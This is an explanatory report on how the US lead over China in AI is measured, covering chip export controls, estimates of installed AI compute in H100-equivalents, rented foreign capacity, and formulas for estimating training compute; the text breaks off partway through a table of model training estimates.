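# Measuring the US–China lead in AI compute and frontier models

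## What does it mean to lead in AI, and why is the lead measured?

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American officials, companies and analysts generally describe the United States as ahead, but they mean different things by it. A country can own more of the specialised chips that AI runs on, put more computing power into its best models, reach a given ability some months earlier, or have more people using its products. These quantities are measured in different units and do not rise and fall together, so observers can disagree about whether the lead is large or almost nonexistent.

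Recent claims about the US lead in AI have referred to different things. In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", citing a government test of models from one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In 2026, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", referring to model size, performance, research output and citations. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* repeated Stanford's statement as a warning.

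The two countries also disagree about what the race is for. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports policy researcher Lennart Heim's view that people have several races in mind: to spread AI through the economy, to build robots, or to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a human across most mental work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that American firms are mostly pursuing AGI, while Chinese firms compete harder on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. If that is right, some of the disagreement over who leads is about which race counts.

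### Chips, models and tests

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the program that uses them. During training, a laboratory feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or do a piece of work. Laboratories pay to train each new model, and their inference costs grow with the number of users. Both training and inference use the same supply of AI chips, or AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are American examples, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese ones. People in the industry use "compute" to mean this processing capacity or an amount of processing done with it. They count the amount of processing in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic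 operation on decimal numbers.

Testers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a marking scheme. The test that Lutnick cited compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them, but its margin varied. NIST found the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. The size of a benchmark lead therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the testers choose.

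Companies also differ in whether they release their models' weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models closed and sell access to the models. Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so anyone can download these open-weight models, alter them and run them on their own machines. This makes it hard to compare how much models are used, because a download brings the developer no revenue and leaves no record of later use. Prices are also hard to compare, because users of free weights still have to pay for the computing to run them. Brookings credits Chinese open models with near-top performance at little or no cost, whereas NIST calculated that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

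### US chip denial from October 2022 to December 2026

Much of the interest in measuring the lead comes from US export controls meant to preserve it. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Sellers needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default, as ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) recounts. To close loopholes, BIS adopted a broader rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, which *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes. The 2023 licence requirement also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A later policy change left this in doubt, so BIS restated it in May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license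 requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

That change concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Policy on individual chips was also unsteady. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the new administration halted sales in April 2025 of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits, and let them resume three months later.

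In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a rule in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. One condition capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker shipped to customers in the United States.

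The events that followed show that a chip permitted for export may not be in use. Chinese customs officials at first turned the H200s away. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August under import licences from Beijing. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each firm's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release of the licence records. They covered nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales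 of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

Far fewer than 900,000 chips can have arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If that had paid for all 900,000, each chip would have cost under $2,700, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

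The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with Chinese firms that rent American chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a speed rating. One H100 scores a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 H100s would reach it. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

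ChinaTechNews objects that the rule governs the hardware but not its rental. The Remote Access Security Act would control rental. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by the start of December. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said at the end of November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

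### Four measures

Most claims about the lead rest on one of four measures. Two of the figures below come from adjacent sentences in an essay by the technology writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026).

| Measure | Question | Recent figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock: all the AI chips in working data centres | How much AI work could the country do at once? | The US has roughly seven times China's capacity | Freedom Frequency |
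| Training compute: the total FLOP spent on one model | How much did a laboratory put into its best model? | No disclosed totals; DeepSeek probably had "far less compute" than OpenAI or Google | Brookings |
| Months of lag | How long do Chinese models take to catch up? | Six to nine months | Freedom Frequency |
| Deployment scale: users, revenue, downloads and the like | Whose AI do people use? | Chinese models lead in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site | Brookings |

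A sevenfold lead and a six-month lead may both be correct, even though the first sounds much larger. Installed stock measures capacity but doesn't show how the chips are used, and a country with a small stock can still gather much of it for one large training run. Training compute is therefore counted separately, though laboratories rarely publish it and outsiders have to estimate it. Heim complained to Ostrovsky that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

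Both of those measures describe the inputs to AI, while a lag in months describes the resulting ability. Converting between them requires a theory of how computing produces ability, one that accounts for better algorithms and for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Heim thinks the performance gap would be wider without distillation. The lag is also the figure newspapers cite first. Volz and Metz (*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, 2026) give around six months as the usual Western estimate, but warn that it hides a more complicated relationship.

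Who leads in deployment depends even more on what is counted. Chinese models lead in downloads. But Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that revenue is the best measure of deployment, because people pay for what they find useful, and on revenue the Americans look far stronger. Alibaba's entire cloud division, of which its Qwen models are only a part, was taking in $22 billion a year in September 2025. OpenAI alone passed $20 billion shortly afterwards. Open weights explain part of the contradiction, because giving a model away attracts downloads but brings in little revenue.

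### Who uses the numbers

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. It also directed CAISI to assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. CAISI carried out the DeepSeek evaluation under that mandate. It found that DeepSeek trailed in both performance and adoption, but that downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Lutnick didn't mention this increase when he summarized the gap.

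Each side in the argument over chip sales uses a count that suits it. Kessler counted deliveries when he spoke of "minimal exports", which made the loosening of controls look small, while Mast counted licences, which made it look very large. Kessler had an interest in the outcome. He had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Critics of the sales preferred to compare stocks of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calculated that the January rule could let 890,000 H200s into China, more than double the number of chips it expected Chinese manufacturers to make in 2026. Janet Egan, who co-wrote the analysis, told Ostrovsky that the United States was "essentially equipping its leading strategic competitor."

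Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks of the lead in terms of markets. In April 2026 he said that conceding China's market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia earns money from sales to China, which is a reason for caution about his conclusion but doesn't refute his argument. CSIS, which doesn't sell chips, is also sceptical of the controls. Its *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* grants that blocking the H20 might give the US more time, but argues that talent, education and research infrastructure would do more to keep the lead.

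The laboratories use the figures too, and not always to make themselves look good. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money, which supporters of the ban can cite in its favor. Money may still be a problem for other Chinese companies. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists limited capital as a constraint alongside the export controls, and notes that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all accused others of distilling their models on a large scale, which implies that some of the Chinese models' performance comes from theirs.

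Chinese state media emphasized deployment. Analysts cited by Tao in the *Global Times* conceded that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing, but they expected demand for affordable AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips. American coverage that week focused on the frontier. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

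### Why a single index does not settle it

In *Quantifying the AI Gap*, Li and Yin (2025) averaged many measures into a single score for each country, 68.1 for the United States and 59.4 for China. They placed each indicator on a scale between a fixed low value and a fixed high one, grouped the indicators under seven headings, and weighted the headings using both expert judgement and data. The points below already include the weights.

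| Heading | Weight | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 9.98 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.03 | 8.72 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.15 | 6.91 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 |

The United States leads China by 2.9 points in technical performance, the category that covers frontier models. China leads by the same margin in social impact, which covers the spread of AI through daily life. These two gaps offset each other, so most of the overall lead of 8.7 points comes from investment and governance. The governance score is based partly on counts of policy documents.

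China would win if social impact had enough weight. On a scale of 100, China leads on that heading by 70 to 41, or 29 points, while the United States leads on the other six together by about 13. If social impact has a weight of *w* and the other headings keep their proportions, the two countries tie when 29*w* = 13(1 − *w*), which gives a *w* of about 31%. Li and Yin chose 10%. Somebody who believes that AI matters mainly through its use could defend a weight of one third, and more data would not show which weight was right.

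The weights are the most visible choice in the index, but other choices also affect the result. Li and Yin cite China's 51.1% share of the world's industrial robot installations under social impact, though it would fit just as well under industry, where it would narrow an American lead. They also cite American private investment at nearly 12 times China's, yet the US leads in industry and economy by only 14.8 to 11.2, because other indicators and the fixed scale offset most of the difference. Compute has no heading of its own, so an official deciding whether to license another shipment of H200s could not use the index to work out how the shipment would affect the lead.

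## How much AI computing power does each country have?

Every national total of AI computing power is an estimate, because nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips. Chip designers publish their revenue and cloud companies publish their spending, but hardly anyone discloses how many chips are in each building or who is using them. Recent estimates of the US lead over China range from about six to one to about eleven to one. Some of that range comes from missing data, but much of it comes from analysts counting different things.

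### Turning different chips into one unit

AI chips differ in processing power, so analysts usually measure their total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak processing rate. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI's inputs, uses this unit. So does *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to count every chip that Chinese firms can use. The B300-equivalent is the same kind of unit, based on a newer Nvidia chip.

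ChinaTalk converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed by the H100's. Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, so ChinaTalk compares them all at one length, eight binary digits (bits). An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's export-compliant H20 can perform 296 trillion, so it counts as about 0.15 H100s. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had legally bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, or about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

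Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its own memory, also limits its performance, so the table converts each chip by bandwidth as well as by peak processing rate. Bandwidth is given in terabytes (trillions of bytes) per second. Most of the rates come from the chips' makers. The B300's processing rate comes from Epoch's data, and the Ascend 910C's is calculated from the ratio ChinaTalk applies.

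| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100-equivalents by processing | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,520 | 0.77 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 0.48 |

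Huawei's newer chip, the 950PR, scores below its 910C, which combines two processors in one package. The comparison somewhat overstates the 910C's advantage because its 8-bit rate is for whole numbers, while the 950PR's is for decimal numbers, which AI developers generally prefer. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also ranks the 950PR below the H100, a chip from 2022.

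The H20 changes most between the two conversions, from about a seventh of an H100 by arithmetic speed to slightly more than one by memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters because a model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 50 gigabytes, an H100 can read them 67 times a second and an H20 can read them 80 times, so the H20 is faster when reading limits the speed, despite its weak arithmetic. ChinaTalk accepts that the H20 may be the better chip for inference. In training, the chip does far more arithmetic for each reading of the weights, so the H100 is much faster. Even in inference, the H20's advantage shrinks when a company answers many users at once, because one reading serves all of them while the amount of arithmetic grows with each user.

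China's total depends heavily on the choice of unit. Measured by bandwidth, the 1.5 million H20s are worth about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their value by processing rate. The difference of nearly 1.6 million is more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips available to Chinese firms. The American total changes much less, because it includes few H20s and a B300 is worth about the same number of H100s by either measure. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, adjusted for both processing rate and bandwidth when it compared the cost of chips.

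Neither column shows how a chip performs in practice. ChinaTalk considers it unclear whether Chinese chips and their software deliver the advertised rates. Large jobs also depend on how fast chips pass data to one another. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was closing the gap in processing and data transfer, but they still expected major bottlenecks to keep China behind.

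### Counting sales and counting data centres

Estimates of AI computing power can start with chip sales, because a few companies design most of the world's AI chips and most of them publish accounts. An analyst splits a company's AI chip revenue among its chip models, divides by price to get the number of each sold, and converts the totals to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch estimate that the leading designers have produced about 20 million H100-equivalents in total.

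This method misses few chips, but it doesn't track them after the sale. Epoch's data also partly identify the owners. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which draws on those data, the main cloud providers with American headquarters hold around 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Identifying the users is harder because cloud providers rent out their chips. ChinaTalk asked the four big American providers what share of their compute serves firms with Chinese headquarters, and none would give an indication.

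The alternative is to start from individual data centers. Epoch's cluster data list 728 groups of AI chips, with locations and sizes from company announcements and press coverage. To compare countries, Epoch kept the 417 whose country, starting date and processing rate it knew, and added up the rates of those already running. In May 2025 the United States had 74.5% of this total and China had 14.1%, which people usually quote as 75% and 15%. The European Union had 4.8%, Norway 1.8% and Japan 1.4%.

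Those shares give the United States a lead of 5.3 to one, but the list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI compute, and it covered some chips much better than others. Epoch estimates that it had found 20–37% of all H100s, under 4% of Google's own chips, about 2% of the chips Nvidia made for China, and almost none of the chips Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design. Epoch warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more.

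Epoch thinks it captured about 15% of the compute of major US companies and about 20% of China's. Dividing each country's share by its coverage gives a rough correction, which raises the US lead from 5.3-fold to about sevenfold. That is close to the sevenfold lead Dan Wang gave in Freedom Frequency, but the coverage figures are too approximate for the agreement to mean much.

Lists of known clusters also miss much of the newest hardware, which US rules are meant to keep out of China. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful documented clusters mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, according to the Institute for Progress. By then, the newer Blackwell generation supplied nearly twice as much installed compute as Hopper.

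Some analysts count electrical capacity instead, and on that measure the gap looks small. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and put their capacity above 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026, a US lead of 2.3 to one. It also found that earlier published estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. But the totals include many data centres that do ordinary computing, and old chips do less AI work per gigawatt than new ones.

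Data centres with the same power capacity can have very different amounts of compute. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that by July, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had finished a 1-gigawatt data centre that uses only domestic chips and had switched on part of it. Epoch's list includes a planned French campus with the same power capacity and 500,000 Blackwell chips, which it estimates are equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s. To match that, Z.ai would need some 1.7 million Ascend 910Cs, about two and a half times as many as ChinaTalk thinks China has ever acquired. Either much of Z.ai's site will stand empty for some time, or its chips will provide far less compute per unit of power than the French campus's.

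### A league table that includes unbuilt data centres

A widely circulated ranking of countries by AI compute from the data graphics site Voronoi (2025) credited the United States with 39.6 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with 23 million, Saudi Arabia with over 7 million, South Korea with 5.1 million and China with 400,000. By these figures, the UAE ranked second and had nearly 60 times as much AI compute as China.

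The ranking also gives the number of chips in each country, but these counts don't fit its totals for computing power. It lists 188,000 chips in the UAE and 23 million H100-equivalents, which would make each chip equal to 122 H100s, while a B300 is equal to only 2.5. The figures for South Korea imply about 255 H100s per chip.

Voronoi names no source, but its totals match Epoch's cluster list when planned sites are left in. Four Emirati entries account for almost the whole 23 million:

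| Site in the UAE | Planned for | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gigawatt UAE–US campus | 2030 | 20 million |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 2029 | 2.5 million |
| Stargate UAE, phase 1 | 2026 | 250,000 |
| Microsoft and G42 site | 2025 | 55,000 |

None of the four was running when Epoch compiled the list. Epoch estimated the largest figure from the site's stated power and completion year, and called the estimate very rough. It gave no chip counts for the two largest sites, so they add to the compute total but not the chip total, which explains the impossible 122. The compute total also counts some capacity more than once, because both phases of Stargate UAE are part of the 5-gigawatt campus.

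South Korea's total of 5.1 million matches the figure for one planned 3-gigawatt site. The American total appears to include 20 million for a Meta campus that Epoch had labelled a rumour and marked "Unlikely". China has only 0.5% of the top ten countries' compute, mainly because the list had no Chinese projects on the scale of those in the Gulf. Voronoi attributed the low score to older processors, which may explain part of it. When Epoch counted only working clusters in the same data, China had 14.1% of the world's compute.

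In the table, Voronoi also wrongly equates 79 million H100-equivalents with 79 exaflops, and compares that figure with the fastest public supercomputer. One H100 performs about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 79 million of them would reach roughly 79,000 exaflops.

### Where China's chips come from

ChinaTalk's count is more useful because it adds up four sources and gives a range for each. It extends to about the end of 2025.

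| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation from reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch's data |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation from known projects |
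| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Estimates of China's legal chip purchases are the most reliable. Nvidia and AMD are public companies, and from late 2022 they sold China special models, so those sales are fairly easy to separate from their other sales. The largest uncertainty is how many A100s China bought, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide before US export controls began. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 200,000, equivalent to 62,000 H100s.

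The H800 shows how much the details of an export rule can affect a count of a country's computing power. Nvidia designed it to get around the October 2022 controls by slowing the connections between chips while keeping processing speed about the same as the H100's. Chinese firms bought about 116,000 H800s in the year before Washington closed this loophole. Together, those chips have more than half the processing power of the 1.5 million H20s that followed.

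Company accounts don't record smuggled chips, so ChinaTalk relied on estimates. For 2024, it used the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, which had a range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100 because smugglers prefer the best chips. For 2025, it ran its own simulation 200,000 times, each time picking a random value for every unknown quantity from a plausible range. The median total was 312,000 H100-equivalents.

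The same simulation gave 240,000 before reports that Supermicro executives had plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, and nobody knows how many similar cases have gone undetected. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the count implies, because Nvidia won't service them when they fail.

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, comes next with an estimated 470,000 chips sold, but these are weak and add only 70,500 H100-equivalents. Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon have each sold between 160,000 and 200,000 chips. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* cites estimates by the research firm IDC that Chinese suppliers had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia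 had 55%.

Estimates of current Chinese output differ much more than estimates of past sales. One approach starts with silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut processors. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. It calculated that if all of them went to Huawei's AI chips, output could reach tens of millions of processors a year. Producing ten million would require only 14 working processors from each of the year's 720,000 wafers.

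Nobody expects Huawei to sell that many, because SMIC has other customers and a processor becomes a usable AI chip only after it is packaged with fast memory, which China struggles to make in quantity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested an assumption it called very aggressive, two million Huawei AI chips in 2026. Feith cites a much lower estimate from the Institute for Progress of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 200,000 to 520,000 chips as powerful as the 910C. The wafer calculation gives only the maximum number of processors, so judging which of these two lower figures is more accurate also requires an estimate of the memory supply.

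Rented capacity is the largest of the four sources and the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk began with clusters that Chinese companies are known to use, especially a ByteDance and Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. It added Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and ranges based on tender documents and other reports for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then multiplied the total by a factor, chosen by judgement, to allow for undiscovered deals.

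Recent cases suggest that some such allowance is needed. ByteDance was renting 2,304 Nvidia B200s in Norway from Nscale, a British cloud company, according to a *Financial Times* report described in Dina's *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (2026). ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of Nscale's sales in 2025, but Nscale didn't name it in its stock market listing documents. The newspaper later found that Nscale had about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese firms, including 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia for Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the Norwegian and Indonesian clusters total about 21,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented capacity. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a far more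 expensive deal in Malaysia.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on these foreign chips, because of the delay in communicating over such distances. This seems unconvincing, since a training run can take place entirely inside one foreign data centre, with the data sent in beforehand and the finished weights sent out afterwards. A reader commenting on the article made a similar objection and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the more serious obstacle.

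ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is probably too wide, given the ranges for its four parts. Those two figures are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the total would reach either one only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the usual way of combining them gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million. However, the ranges for the parts may be too narrow, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only that its total is within a factor of ten.

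There are two outside checks on this estimate. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, calculated how much computing China's models would need for training and use, and arrived at nearly the same 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after finishing. The second check is an official speech by the Chinese government, cited by the reader who objected about training, that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese official totals usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with 1.8 million from ChinaTalk's three sources of compute inside China.

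Counting chips by user instead of owner reduces the American lead by up to 40%. American cloud providers own about 16 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese firms hold about 1.8 million at home, so the lead by ownership is nearly nine to one. If Chinese firms rent all of their foreign capacity from those American providers, the balance by user is 15 million to 2.8 million, or 5.3 to one. The true reduction is smaller because some of the capacity is rented from providers that aren't American.

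### Estimates for the end of 2026

In December 2026, the Institute for Progress published Konstantin Pilz and Khan's estimates of the American lead, calculated in several of these ways. Their figures are for the end of the year.

| What they compared | US lead over China |
|---|---|
| Compute by location of the data centre | About 11 to 1 |
| Compute by home country of the user | 8.1 to 1 |
| Five largest developers on each side, by processing rate | 10 to 1 (80% interval: 6 to 18) |
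| The same developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |

The top two rows differ because companies use chips outside their own country. For the lead to fall from 11 to 8.1, Chinese firms must be renting compute abroad equal to at least a third of the compute located in China. ChinaTalk's figures imply a higher share, about 56%. Counting by location doesn't require guessing who rents the chips, and it is the right measure of what a government could seize or switch off. Counting by user rests on weaker evidence, but it is a better measure of what Chinese companies can build and run.

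The lead of the big US developers over their Chinese counterparts falls from 10 times to 6.2 times when measured by memory bandwidth. China's large holdings of H20s would narrow the lead on this measure. Developers use their chips for both training and inference, so neither ratio describes all of their work, but someone mainly interested in how many users China can serve has good reason to use the lower one.

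Pilz and Khan's 80% interval for the ratio among the five largest developers is wide, running from 6 to 18. The other estimates in circulation fall within it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage at nine to one in October, and Wang put it at seven to one a few weeks later. The two estimates may differ only because they count the same chips differently.

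Much larger ratios usually refer to new chips. The Institute for Progress once calculated that the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any chips. The ratio for total installed computing power changes more slowly because it also includes everything China bought or made in earlier years.

National totals also don't show how unevenly chips are divided among companies. Pilz and Khan estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic each have about 1.8 million B300-equivalents, compared with 350,000 for Seed, the ByteDance division that develops its models, and 35,000 for DeepSeek. That is about 5 times as much compute as Seed and 51 times as much as DeepSeek. At 2.5 H100s per B300, each American company now has the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all Chinese firms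 combined about a year earlier.

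## How much computing goes into training each country's leading models?

Leading Chinese developers often publish the numbers outsiders need to estimate training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model. Most leading American developers no longer do, and estimates of the US lead in training compute range from about fourfold to more than a hundredfold.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

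The standard estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula uses active parameters because many leading models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks.

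*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, that gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate about 18 times too high.

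*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. So training it took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is bigger still. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. Its training compute can only be estimated as a range because no token count is available. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot's earlier K2 model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3 would have needed about as much compute as V4-Pro if it trained on that many tokens, and more than twice as much, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, if it trained on V4-Pro's 33 trillion.

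The formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another. In a standard design, this computation quadruples when the text doubles in length, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling. DeepSeek began training V4 on passages of about 4,000 tokens and gradually lengthened them to a million, so the omission probably matters little for the early part of the run.

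A second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the total at 2.788 million chip-hours. An H800 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The first method's figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP therefore implies a utilisation (the fraction of peak speed achieved) of 33%.

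That is plausible but near the top of the 15–35% that Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis. Their range would put V3 at 1.5 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also used 8-bit arithmetic, and the higher peak speed that Denain and Wu use for 8-bit training raises the range to 2.3 to 5.3 × 10^24. The two methods agree, but the second is uncertain by more than a factor of two even when the number of chip-hours is public. However, it also works for a company that hides its model's size, provided outsiders know enough about its data centres.

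### Which models to compare

Epoch AI publishes training compute estimates for individual models, each with a confidence label. The table gives some of these estimates for models released in 2025. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score of ability.

| Model (developer) | Country | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
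|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | US | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | US | 350 | Likely | 138.7 |
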